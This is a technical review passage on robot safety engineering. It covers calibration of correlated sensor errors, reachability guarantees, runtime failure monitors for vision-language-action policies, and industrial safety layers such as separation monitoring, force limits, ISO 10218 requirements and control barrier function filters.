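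Errors in real systems are likely to be related. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) reviewed faults in cameras, lidar and radar in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. They consider independence a reasonable assumption when low sun blinds a camera but leaves the radar unaffected. The assumption can fail when software delays the data before the car combines it, or when a sensor shifts on its mounting. After such a shift, each sensor still appears to work normally, but their measurements no longer line up.

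Using several neural networks doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) found in preliminary tests that independence couldn't be assumed, even when the networks received different data. The tests used images of digits seen from different directions, so they don't measure the correlation between a car's camera and its radar.

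### Calibrating the combination

Joint calibration uses records of both modules' errors on the same cases, from which the correlation between those errors can be estimated. In Baral's simulation, 250 such cases kept the forecast's coverage within two percentage points of the target in over 92% of repeated calibrations, and 1,000 cases did so nearly every time. Two modules with normally distributed errors have only one correlation to estimate, but ten would have 45, and in a real system the correlations may change with the lighting or the type of street. Baral considers estimating the full relationship between errors in such systems impractical.

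Conformal prediction can avoid estimating correlations by giving each case the worst of its modules' scores. KnowNo treats the steps of a task this way. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) applies the idea to software that finds names in a text, looks them up and classifies them. With a 90% target, this kept all three stages within their thresholds in 96.4% of cases, compared with 93.4% for the union bound and 86.5% for separate calibration.

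These figures are weak evidence that joint calibration reduces mistakes. Kotte's scores measure the software's confidence in its top answer, whether or not that answer is right, so a confident mistake counts as covered. A robot's modules would also need comparable scores. If one module's error is in metres and another's is a probability, engineers have to rescale them before taking the worst score.

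If no joint records exist, engineers can assume the worst possible correlation. The standard deviation of the forecast is then at most $\sigma_p + H\sigma_v$, or 0.90 metres, which gives an interval of ±1.76 metres. This is almost exactly right if the correlation is 0.9, but two and a half times as wide as necessary if it is −0.9. If engineers can show that the correlation always lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the interval shrinks to ±1.56 metres.

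Turning a standard deviation into a 95% interval this way assumes that the forecast error is normally distributed. The union bound doesn't require that assumption. If the position and velocity intervals each fail in 2.5% of cases, adding the position margin to three times the velocity margin gives a forecast interval that fails in at most 5% of cases. For Baral's modules, this interval is ±2.02 metres.

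The remaining option is to calibrate the final result. Engineers run the complete system, measure the distance between each forecast and where the obstacle went, and compute a conformal threshold from those distances. The distances already reflect any correlation between the errors of the system's parts. The worst-viewpoint margin in *Perceive With Confidence* does something similar for perception and planning together.

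| Method | Records needed | Interval at correlation 0.9 | Interval at correlation −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume independence | Each module's errors | ±1.31 m (too narrow) | ±1.31 m |
| Joint calibration | Both modules' errors on the same cases | ±1.72 m | ±0.70 m |
| Worst-case correlation | Each module's errors | ±1.76 m | ±1.76 m |
| Union bound | Each module's errors | ±2.02 m | ±2.02 m |
| Calibrate the forecast | Forecasts and actual positions | About ±1.72 m | About ±0.70 m |

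Calibrating the final result gives the most direct guarantee, but it uses records from the whole system, which engineers have to collect again if they replace the camera or retrain the velocity module. If they calibrate each module separately and use the union bound, they may need to recalibrate only the changed part, as long as the change doesn't affect the conditions in which the other modules operate.

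Whole-system records are slow to collect when the outcome is rare. *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (2016) notes that estimating collision probabilities of 1% or less may take an enormous number of simulated runs. Measuring a 1% rate to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 38,000 independent runs at 95% confidence. A simulator may finish these in an afternoon, but a robot that needs a minute per run would take about 26 continuous days.

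A stricter threshold also reduces failures only if it changes something that causes them. In KnowNo's kitchen experiments, about 14% of the robot's low-level actions failed. Calibrating on completed tasks would have revealed these failures, but asking more questions about which drawer to open wouldn't have made the gripper more reliable. To get the failure rate well below 14%, engineers would have needed to improve the robot's skills or let it decline tasks.

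### From perception errors to reachable positions

If engineers know a robot's equations of motion, they can calibrate its perception alone and calculate how perception errors affect its motion. Reachability analysis computes every state a robot could reach from a given set of starting states. Cameras and lidar usually make this difficult, because nobody has equations that predict every image. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, replace the missing equations with a conformal bound on the perception error.

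Suppose a small car is between 1.0 and 1.2 metres from a wall and its perception error is at most 10 centimetres. The controller could receive any distance from 0.9 to 1.3 metres. The software works out all the steering commands these readings could produce, then all the positions the car could reach a tenth of a second later. It repeats the calculation from those positions. If the car doesn't touch the wall in any of the calculated positions, it can't hit the wall while the perception error stays within 10 centimetres.

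Errors at different moments can be correlated without causing a problem here, because the calculation allows every combination of errors within the bound. But it also includes unlikely combinations, such as the largest possible error towards the wall at every step, so the sets grow quickly, which makes a tight error bound important.

Geng and colleagues tighten the bound by letting it vary with the robot's state. In their racing-car test, the lidar-based estimates were much worse near a corner than in the straight corridor. The software divides the space into regions and gives each recorded run one score per region, the largest perception error in that region. Each region $i$ gets its own conformal bound $\eta_i$ and its own error rate $\alpha_i$. By the union bound, all the error bounds hold throughout a run with probability at least

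$$1-\sum_i \alpha_i .$$

With a total error rate of 5%, the calculated sets contain the car's whole path in at least 95% of runs.

The researchers compared error bounds that varied by region with bounds that varied over time. For the racing car, nine regions gave a guaranteed distance of 21 centimetres from the wall over 50 steps, compared with 20 centimetres for the best time-based bounds, and the calculation took 212 hours. The benefit of using regions was clearer in a simulation of a car climbing a hill with blurred camera images, where seven regions made the reachable sets 21% smaller in total. That calculation took 256 hours instead of 48, because the software has to follow both possibilities when a set overlaps two regions.

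On 2,000 new racing-car runs, the perception errors stayed within the nine-region bounds 97.5% of the time, above the 95% target. Geng and colleagues attribute the excess to the union bound. However, the guarantee does not account for errors in the equations of motion, which the calculation treats as exact and which assume that the wheels never slip. The guarantee also requires new runs to have the same controller and the same distribution of starting positions as the recorded ones.

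### Most outcomes and all possible outcomes

Other methods estimate the reachable set without equations by simulating many runs and drawing a boundary around the end points. The boundary is guaranteed to contain, say, 99% of new end points. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a set may still be far from the set of all possible outcomes. If a delivery robot ends up in the correct corridor in 99.5% of runs and at the bottom of a staircase in the other 0.5%, a boundary around the corridor alone meets the 99% guarantee.

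Liu and colleagues calculate how many samples it takes to get the shape of the whole set right, so that no possible outcome lies further than a distance $r$ from the estimate and the estimate extends no further than $r$ beyond the true set. For any method based on independent samples, there are systems on which it fails with probability greater than $\delta$ if the number of samples is below

$$\frac{1}{2^{\,n+1}}\left(\frac{e^{LT}R}{r}\right)^{n}\ln\frac{1}{2\delta}.$$

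Here $n$ is the number of variables that describe the robot's state, $R$ is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set, and $e^{LT}$ bounds the factor by which the gap between neighbouring runs can grow in time $T$. Suppose $r$ is a tenth of $R$, gaps can grow by a factor of 2.7, and $\delta$ is 5%. The formula then gives about 39,000 samples for four state variables and 1.3 billion for eight.

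This is a worst case, and a particular robot may need far fewer samples. In simulations of a robot arm, halving the error took about 12 times as many samples for two joints (four state variables) and about 65 times as many for four joints (eight variables). Choosing starting states likely to reveal new outcomes reduced these factors to about 7 and 23.

The argument doesn't invalidate a limit on the probability of collision. If a set contains the robot's whole path in 95% of runs and doesn't touch the wall, the robot hits the wall in at most 5% of runs. But the set doesn't show what happens in the other 5%. Geng and colleagues' car might stray a centimetre outside the calculated area or drive into the wall at full speed, and either would count as one miss.

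## Detecting failure while the robot is running

A guarantee calculated in advance limits how often a robot fails, but it doesn't identify which runs will fail. A runtime monitor is a program that watches the robot and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. Most of the recent monitors are for vision-language-action models (VLAs) and similar networks that learn movements from human demonstrations. These networks may keep moving the robot's arm after the task has gone wrong.

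### From the robot's signals to an alarm

A few times a second, the monitor receives some of the robot's signals, which can be camera images, the movements the network has just planned, or the network's internal activations (the numbers it computes between the image and the movement). The monitor turns these signals into a failure score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The robot can then stop, go back to an earlier position or hand control to a person. For instance, *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) measures how far a VLA's activations are from those in normal runs, and can pause the robot before its next movement if the distance is too large.

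Conformal prediction sets the threshold from successful runs. Because a single high score raises an alarm, the software takes the highest score from each run and sorts them. With 50 successful runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the usual rule rounds 51 × 0.95 = 48.45 up to 49, so the threshold is the 49th smallest of these scores. A new successful run under the same conditions has a 2/51, or 3.9%, chance of setting off the alarm.

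Many monitors use a threshold that changes during the run. A high score may be normal while the gripper closes on a bowl but unusual while the arm crosses empty space. The software therefore calculates the average score $\mu_t$ of successful runs at each moment $t$ and adds a margin $h_t$. It sets the margins so that a new successful run stays below $\mu_t+h_t$ from start to finish with the required probability. This works best if runs proceed at a similar pace. A slow but successful run may reach the grasp after the threshold has dropped again, which can cause a false alarm.

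Both kinds of threshold limit false alarms, meaning alarms in runs that would have succeeded. They are calculated only from successful runs, so the limit doesn't show what share of failures the monitor catches. A monitor that gave each run a random score would meet a 5% limit on false alarms but catch only about 5% of failures. *SAFECAST* (2026) explains that a stricter limit raises the threshold, which also makes failures harder to catch.

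Engineers therefore have to test a monitor on failed runs as well. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) sets two aims for such a monitor: distinguishing failed runs from successful ones and detecting failures early.

### Plans that keep changing

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sentinel, which combines a fast check of the robot's plans with a slower check of its progress. The paper tests Sentinel on diffusion policies, networks that generate a movement by gradually removing noise from a random sequence of positions.

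Suppose such a policy plans 16 movements, carries out eight and then plans again. The last eight movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one, so they should roughly agree. Two individual plans can differ harmlessly, because the policy may have two good ways around an obstacle. Sentinel therefore samples many plans each time, measures the statistical distance $D$ between the old group and the new one, and adds up the distances:

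$$\eta_t = \sum_{i} D(\text{old plans}_i,\ \text{new plans}_i).$$

The score grows quickly if the policy keeps switching between going left and going right.

A robot can also fail while its plans agree perfectly with each other, for example by standing still or confidently putting an object in the wrong place. To catch these failures, Sentinel gives a vision-language model a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and the model judges whether the robot is failing. OpenAI's GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which the researchers considered acceptable because a stalled robot rarely needs urgent attention. Sentinel stops the robot if either check raises an alarm.

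In simulated tasks where most failures involved a lack of progress, the consistency check caught only 44% of failures. Adding the vision-language model raised the detection rate to 93% and the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. On a real robot pushing a chair, the consistency check caught eight of ten failures, GPT-4o caught nine, and together they caught all ten, with one false alarm in ten successful runs. With only ten failures tested, the true combined detection rate could still be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level.

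The guarantee on false alarms was also weak in the chair test. Agia and colleagues aimed for a 5% limit but calibrated on ten successful runs, and the conformal rule needs at least 19 for that limit. The lowest limit that ten runs can guarantee is 1/11, or about 9%, with the threshold set at the highest score. The limit covers only the consistency check, so GPT-4o can add false alarms.

A simulated test with boxes of unfamiliar sizes supports Lin and colleagues' point that unfamiliar input isn't necessarily unsafe. The policy still closed 41% of these boxes. Three monitors that measured how unfamiliar the scene looked raised an alarm in all of those successful runs, while Sentinel's consistency check raised one in 7% of them.

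### Learning only from successful runs

People can't record every way a robot might fail at folding a towel, so *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, a monitor that learns from successful runs alone.

In its most consistent version, a network learns to turn the camera and robot data from successful runs into standard random noise centred on zero. New data that resembles a successful run ends up near zero, while unusual data usually ends up further away. The failure score is the squared distance from zero, and the threshold for flagging a failure changes during the run. In a simulated task of putting a square on a peg, the score jumped when the square slipped out of the gripper.

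Each score took about 0.04 seconds to compute. Sentinel's consistency check took 1.45 seconds on the same processor, because the policy had to generate 256 plans each time. In simulation, the check usually raised its alarms after the average successful run would have ended.

Xu and colleagues tested several scores in four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so guessing gives 50%. The best scores averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Engineers would have to choose one score in advance, so they should expect somewhat less.

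### Reading a VLA's internal activations

A household VLA may receive an instruction that was not in its training data, so a monitor that works only on familiar tasks has limited value. *SAFE* (2025) presents a monitor intended for new tasks. It reads the activations in the VLA's last layer, just before the model turns them into movements. In failing runs from different tasks, these activations moved into the same region. When a robot dropped a pot halfway through a task, the activations were normal until the drop and then entered that region.

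A small network learns to recognise the pattern from successful and failed runs. People need to label only whether each run succeeded, not when a failed run went wrong. One version of the network scores each moment from 0 to 1 and adds up the scores, so evidence of failure accumulates. The alarm threshold comes from successful runs on familiar tasks.

The paper compares monitors by how often they score a failed run higher than a successful one. Guessing gives 50%. These are averages over simulated tests with up to three VLAs:

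| Failure score | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the chosen movement | 48% | 55% |
| Consistency of successive plans, from Sentinel | 63% | 65% |
| Distance from successful runs, from FAIL-Detect | 80% | 71% |
| SAFE, adding version | 81% | 78% |

SAFE was clearly better than FAIL-Detect's score on new tasks but hardly better on familiar ones, and FAIL-Detect's score needs no examples of failed runs. The comparison may understate how well Sentinel's check works, because it used ten sampled plans here instead of 256. The VLA's own movement probabilities were nearly useless for detecting failure, which fits the earlier finding that they can be low for reasons unrelated to success.

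### Disagreement between altered copies

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) estimates uncertainty for VLAs that don't assign probabilities to their movements. It makes four copies of the network, each with small random changes to some of its weights. All five networks plan from the same image and starting noise, but only the original moves the robot. The failure score is the variance between the five plans, averaged over the last five planning steps. If the training data clearly determined the right movement, small changes to the weights should make little difference to the plan.

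They tested this with the VLA π0.5 in 6,000 simulated runs, moving objects, changing the surroundings or altering the objects' appearance. The score ranked a failed run above a successful one 86.6% of the time on average, compared with 81.4% for sampling five plans from the unaltered model and 73.6% for RND, a detector that measures how unfamiliar the activations are.

The order changed on a real TM5-900 arm that had to put a cup in a box. Lee and Har calibrated the monitors on 20 successful runs with a green cup and tested them on 50 runs with a black one. RND reached 94.8% and the altered copies 86.2%. Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliar activations may be a better sign of failure when the robot does a single task in a fixed setting. They applied the monitors to recorded data, so no alarm stopped the arm.

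Planning five times also takes extra computation. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, avoid this by comparing the current activations $z$ with the activations $Z$ from the training demonstrations:

$$u(z) = 1 - k(z,Z)\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z).$$

Here $k$ measures similarity, from nearly 0 for very different activations to 1 for identical ones. The matrix $K$ contains the similarities between demonstrations, so near-duplicates don't count twice. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With a single demonstration, a similarity of 0.9 gives an uncertainty of about 0.19, and a similarity of 0.5 gives about 0.75.

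Keller and colleagues tested this in simulation with SmolVLA, a small VLA, on ten household tasks, and compared it with the disagreement between two separately trained policies. The two methods were about equally good at identifying tasks with low success rates and at choosing which starting situations to hand to a stronger policy. The new score was up to about 50 times faster to compute.

The researchers also found a weakness in this kind of test. A score does well on it mostly by recognising tasks that the demonstrations cover poorly. It is much less useful for predicting which runs of one task will fail, because chance variation in the movements obscures the differences. When the researchers deliberately altered the inputs, separate scores for the cameras, the instruction and the robot's position could identify which input was unfamiliar. An engineer could then check a camera before recording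 more demonstrations.

### Limits on missed failures as well as false alarms

A guarantee on the share of failures caught requires failed runs in the calibration set. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses failed runs to calibrate a monitor called VLA-TuG. Like SAFE, it reads a VLA's activations, but it also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or a wrong object.

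The two monitors learn from different parts of a failed run. SAFE's training treats every moment of the run as a failure, including those after the mistake. Podolinsky and colleagues use only the moments up to the mistake, because they want the network to learn what comes before a failure. They used Google's Gemini to label the time and type of each failure from video, for about one cent per failed run.

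To set the threshold, the software tries 181 values and counts two kinds of error for each: successful runs that raised an alarm, and failed runs that had raised none by the time of the mistake. A binomial test, similar to the one Iqbal used for reasoning policies, checks whether both counts are low enough. With 90% confidence, every threshold that passes keeps both kinds of error within their limits on new runs of familiar tasks. If none passes, the method gives no threshold.

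The researchers repeated the experiment 14 times with different training data or held-out tasks, using the VLA GR00T N1.7 in simulation. The table shows the strongest detection guarantee that at least half of the repetitions could support. It also shows the average results on new tasks, where the guarantee doesn't formally apply.

| False-alarm limit | Guaranteed early detection | Repetitions with a threshold | False alarms, new tasks | Early detection, new tasks |
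|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 9.8% | 27.1% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 15.5% | 37.0% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 24.5% | 50.6% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 59.2% | 77.6% |

These guarantees are modest. To guarantee catching 65% of failures in time, engineers would have to accept alarms in up to half of all successful runs. With false alarms limited to 10%, the method could guarantee a useful detection rate in fewer than half of the repetitions. Still, finding out that no useful guarantee is available is more informative than getting an ordinary conformal threshold, which always exists and doesn't show that the monitor may miss most failures.

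Podolinsky and colleagues point out that ordinary thresholds with a 10% limit stayed within that limit in only 57% of the repetitions, even on familiar tasks. This is consistent with the conformal guarantee, which applies only to the average rate over calibration sets, and that average was 9.3%. The joint method protects against an unlucky calibration set, as KnowNo's extra margin does. The comparison also somewhat favours the joint method, because its results leave out the repetitions in which it gave no threshold.

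The evidence from a real Kinova arm is much weaker. The score here is the share of failures caught in time, averaged over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, and guessing scores about 20%. On tasks held out of training, VLA-TuG scored 25.8% and a version of SAFE scored 25.1%. VLA-TuG's first guess at the type of failure was right 21.7% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In two demonstrations, one simulated and one real, software paused the VLA after an alarm and corrected the movement, and the task then succeeded. The paper doesn't measure how often such corrections work.

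### New tasks need new thresholds

Monitors for VLAs often get their thresholds from successful runs on familiar tasks, as in *FailureSpot* (2026) and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026). *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* acknowledges that the guarantee requires new runs to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, but argues that the thresholds should still transfer well because successful runs scored similarly on familiar and new tasks.

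That stability may be specific to its scores. When Podolinsky and colleagues applied a time-varying conformal threshold to their own scores, a 20% limit led to false alarms in 30.7% of successful runs on new tasks, and a 50% limit led to false alarms in 83.1%. Lee and Har kept their thresholds unchanged across 12 sets of altered tasks. Their monitor was the only one of five that, in every set, caught at least 40% of failures and raised no alarm in at least 40% of successful runs.

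Small changes to a real robot's surroundings can make an alarm threshold unreliable. Xu and colleagues calibrated thresholds in their robot's usual conditions, then either crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it or replaced a white or grey towel with a green one. Several monitors raised an alarm in most runs, including successful ones. The robot often moved slowly or jerkily even when it succeeded, so the researchers suggest that some of the alarms in successful runs may have been justified. Thresholds calibrated on successful runs in the new conditions worked better.

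Collecting calibration runs takes time because each new set of conditions needs its own. Adapting the threshold during use would require knowing whether each alarm was right, but if the robot stops at an alarm, no one can tell whether it would have failed.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a robot fails in 5% of runs, and its monitor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of successful runs. In 1,000 runs, this gives:

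| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 runs that fail | 45 | 5 |
| 950 runs that succeed | 95 | 855 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms are real, or about one in three. The general formula is

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f},$$

where $p$ is the share of runs that fail, $d$ the share of failures that the monitor catches and $f$ the false-alarm rate. If the robot failed in 30% of runs, the same monitor would be right about four times in five. Making the robot more reliable therefore makes its alarms less trustworthy. For nine alarms in ten to be real at a 5% failure rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5%, which requires at least 199 successful runs for calibration if the limit is 0.5%.

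Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that at least 58% to 71% of their monitor's alarms are real, depending on the limits. That calculation uses the failure rate, and more than half of their calibration runs were failures. If 5% of runs failed, the same formula would give a lower bound of only 8%, with a 20% limit on false alarms and guaranteed detection of at least 35% of failures.

Whether false alarms matter depends on how much time they waste. If catching a failure early saves 40 seconds, and a false alarm wastes 40 seconds on a reset and a new attempt, the monitor in the example above saves 30 minutes and wastes 63. It would break even at 45 false alarms, or 4.7% of successful runs.

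Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, made this comparison for two VLAs in simulation, counting both the time spent and the effort of resets. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the start would reduce the total effort only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. The calculation covers effort wasted in runs that ran out of time, and a monitor that prevents injuries could be worth having even with far more false alarms.

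### Whether the alarm comes in time

An alarm prevents harm only if enough time remains to act on it:

$$\text{warning time} > \text{monitor's delay} + \text{stopping time},$$

where the warning time runs from the first sign of trouble in the monitor's data to the harm. A bowl that slips from a hand 90 centimetres above the floor lands 0.43 seconds later. In Podolinsky and colleagues' main simulated tests, the VLA planned a new movement every 0.4 seconds, and the monitor produced one score per plan. An alarm that depends on seeing the bowl fall would come at about the moment it landed, so the monitor has to detect the loose grip beforehand.

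A monitor's delay adds to a moving robot's stopping distance. Suppose a robot travels at 1 metre per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Braking alone then takes half a second and 25 centimetres. The table applies the delays from the tests above to this robot.

| Monitor | Delay | Distance before the robot stops |
|---|---|---|
| One score per plan, as in VLA-TuG | Up to 0.4 s | Up to 0.65 m |
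| Sentinel's consistency check, with 256 plans | 1.45 s | 1.70 m |
| GPT-4o judging a video | 14 s | 14.25 m |

These distances assume that the first score after the sign of trouble sets off the alarm, but the score often takes longer to cross the threshold. In the failed runs that Lee and Har's altered copies caught, the alarm came on average 56% of the way through. Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm as early even if it comes at the same instant as the mistake, which leaves no time to stop.

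The robot also needs a response that works. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the simulation's state at points throughout 66 failed runs and restarted it many times from each one. They counted a point as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%. If the VLA simply continued, 14 runs had a recoverable point. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, released what it was holding if necessary and pulled back, raised this to 34. In the other 32 runs, neither response would have been likely to save the task, however early the alarm. In some other tests, the script made recovery less likely.

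### Shared blind spots

SAFE, VLA-TuG and Lee and Har's altered copies all use the same camera images that the VLA uses to choose its movements. If a glass bowl is invisible in those images, the VLA may move the arm into it, and its activations will look like those from an empty counter. Lee and Har's original model and its four copies can all plan the same bad movement. Changing the threshold can't correct this, because two scenes that produce identical data also produce identical scores.

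Sentinel's vision-language model is a separate network from the policy, so it may detect a mistake that the policy has missed. But it relies on the robot's own video, so it can't detect an object that the camera failed to capture. Keller and colleagues' score would flag an unfamiliar view, such as one from a displaced camera, but it would miss an invisible bowl on a counter because the view would still look familiar.

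A monitor can detect such errors only if it receives other information. Xu and colleagues suggest adding sound or touch. A force sensor in the wrist would register contact with the glass bowl even if the camera image still showed an empty counter. However, the arm would already have touched the bowl by then.

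## Safety layers that do not depend on the planner

A laser scanner beside a factory robot can stop the arm when someone walks up to it, whatever step the planner has selected. The scanner and the circuit that stops the motors work without checking whether that step is correct. Engineers use such layers to limit the harm when the planner, the perception software or a runtime alarm fails.

### Keeping a distance from people

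Industrial robots that share a space with workers often use speed and separation monitoring. The robot slows down as a person approaches, so that it can always stop before the two meet. Suppose the robot moves towards the person at speed $v_r$ and the person walks towards the robot at speed $v_h$. The system takes a time $T_r$ to react, and the robot then brakes with deceleration $a$. The two must stay at least this far apart:

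$$S = v_h\left(T_r+\frac{v_r}{a}\right) + v_r T_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2a} + C .$$

The first term is the distance the person walks before the robot stops. The next two are the distances the robot travels before and during braking. $C$ is an allowance for the person's reach and for errors in the measured positions.

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) assumes, for a ceiling-mounted arm, a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared and an allowance of 0.25 metres. An arm moving at 1 metre per second then takes 0.4 seconds to brake. Over the reaction and braking time, the person walks 0.88 metres, and the arm travels 0.15 metres before braking and 0.20 metres during it. With the allowance, the protective distance is 1.48 metres.

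A controller uses the same formula in reverse. It measures the distance $d$ and calculates the highest speed from which the arm could still stop in time:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2+(aT_r)^2+2a(d-C)} - aT_r - v_h .$$

| Distance to the person | Highest speed towards them |
|---|---|
| 2.00 m | 1.41 m/s |
| 1.48 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 1.00 m | 0.56 m/s |
| 0.49 m or less | 0 |

Many installations use a simpler rule. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a horizontal laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field around the arm. When someone enters the warning field, the arm slows in proportion to how close they are. It stops when they reach the protective field.

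The planner can't affect any of this, but the calculation still depends on assumptions about the world. If the person runs at 3 metres per second instead of walking, a distance of 1.48 metres is too short. The person and the arm meet after about 0.39 seconds, while the arm is still moving at 0.4 metres per second. A horizontal scanner also covers only one plane, so it can detect a worker's legs but not a hand stretched out above the beam.

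The rule can also make a robot very slow. Parma and colleagues simulated 15,000 seconds of pick-and-place work near a person whose movements they had recorded. With the standard speed limit, the arm completed 41 laps. A controller that also used the person's acceleration, and could steer the arm off its path, completed 994. This controller assumes that the acceleration stays constant while the arm brakes, and the researchers rely on the 25-centimetre allowance to cover the error if it changes.

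### Limiting the force of a contact

Some tasks require the robot and the person to touch, for instance when they carry a part together. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the robot slow enough that a collision stays below a force limit. As *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains, the rule limits the energy that passes to the person and converts this into a maximum speed. If the body part behaves like a spring with stiffness $k$, the limit is

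$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k\,m}}, \qquad \frac1m = \frac1{m_r}+\frac1{m_h},$$

where $F_{\max}$ is the largest permitted force, $m_r$ is the moving mass of the robot and $m_h$ that of the body part.

With a force limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, 40 kilograms for the person's torso and 4 kilograms for the arm, the arm may move at up to 0.46 metres per second. If it picks up a pan that adds 4 kilograms, the speed limit falls to 0.34 metres per second. If the software doesn't account for the pan, the arm keeps moving at the original speed and would hit a person with a force of about 190 newtons. A wrong figure for the load therefore weakens this layer as well, even though the planner has no part in it.

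A force limit that suits a rounded gripper doesn't suit a knife, because the blade concentrates the force on a small area. The industrial rules limit pressure as well as force, so whoever installs the robot has to consider the tool it holds.

### How often a safety function may fail

ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions such as a protective stop by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level corresponds to a range of probabilities that the function fails dangerously in an hour of operation. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act if needed, but it leads to harm only if someone needs protection while the function isn't working.

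| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| b | Between 3 in a million and 1 in 100,000 |
| d | Between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million |

At the highest failure rate that level d allows, a company with 1,000 robots that each run for 2,000 hours a year should expect any one safety function to fail dangerously about twice a year across the fleet. A planner that makes 20 choices an hour and gets 15% of them wrong makes three wrong choices every hour. Most wrong choices endanger nobody, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. But the planner's rate is three million times higher, and no calibration set of a few hundred examples could close that gap. Engineers reach level d with simple, often duplicated components that test themselves, and calculate the failure rate from data on those components.

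ISO 10218 specifies which level an industrial robot needs. Its first part covers the robot and its second part the finished installation. The current edition of the first part dates from 5 February 2025, according to the catalogue of BSI, the British standards body (*ISO 10218-1:2025*, 2025). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the previous edition, from 2011, which required level d for every robot. The new edition requires level d for most robots but only level b for those in Class I, whose moving parts weigh at most 10 kilograms, push with at most 50 newtons and move at no more than 250 millimetres per second.

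The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot" and refers to collaborative applications instead, because the same arm can be safe with a sponge and dangerous with a blade. The edition incorporates the rules on separation and contact force, which ISO had published separately in 2016. Manufacturers must now report each safety function's failure rate and response time. An installer needs the response time for $T_r$ in the separation formula.

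According to the trade magazine Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the 2011 edition required just a few safety functions and the new one requires more than 20. If a robot had 20 functions, each with the highest failure rate that level d allows, their combined rate would be at most one dangerous failure in 50,000 hours by the union bound, or 25 years of single-shift work.

Several of these functions concern stopping. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop uses the motors to brake the robot, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brakes with the motors but keeps them powered while a monitor checks that the robot remains still. The new edition adds functions that limit a robot's stopping time and distance, so the braking figures in the separation formula stay valid. It also requires the arm to hold its position if the power fails.

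A performance level describes faults inside the safety function, not what the sensor can see, so a scanner with no faults still misses a worker behind a pillar. ISO 10218 also doesn't cover the robot with the two bowls. Hartmann and colleagues list household products, medical robots and service robots for the public among the standard's exclusions.

### Filtering commands before they reach the motors

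A safety filter checks every command from the planner or the neural network and changes it only as much as necessary. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity $h$ that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The filter accepts only commands that satisfy

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h ,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the limit, $h$ may fall quickly. Near the limit it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. A robot that starts with a positive $h$ therefore never crosses the limit. A larger $\alpha$ lets the robot get closer before the filter steps in.

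Consider a robot driving straight towards a wall at speed $v$. It can brake at up to $b$ metres per second squared and should stop at least $d_{\min}$ from the wall. A suitable barrier function is the distance left over after braking:

$$h = d - d_{\min} - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

If the planner requests an acceleration $u$, then $\dot h = -v - vu/b$, and the inequality becomes

$$u \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v}-1\right).$$

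With a speed of 1 metre per second, braking of 2 metres per second squared, a minimum distance of 30 centimetres and an $\alpha$ of 1 per second, the filter gives these limits:

| Distance to the wall | $h$ | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 m | 1.45 m | Acceleration of up to 0.9 m/s² |
| 1.00 m | 0.45 m | Braking at 1.1 m/s² or harder |
| 0.55 m | 0 | Full braking only |

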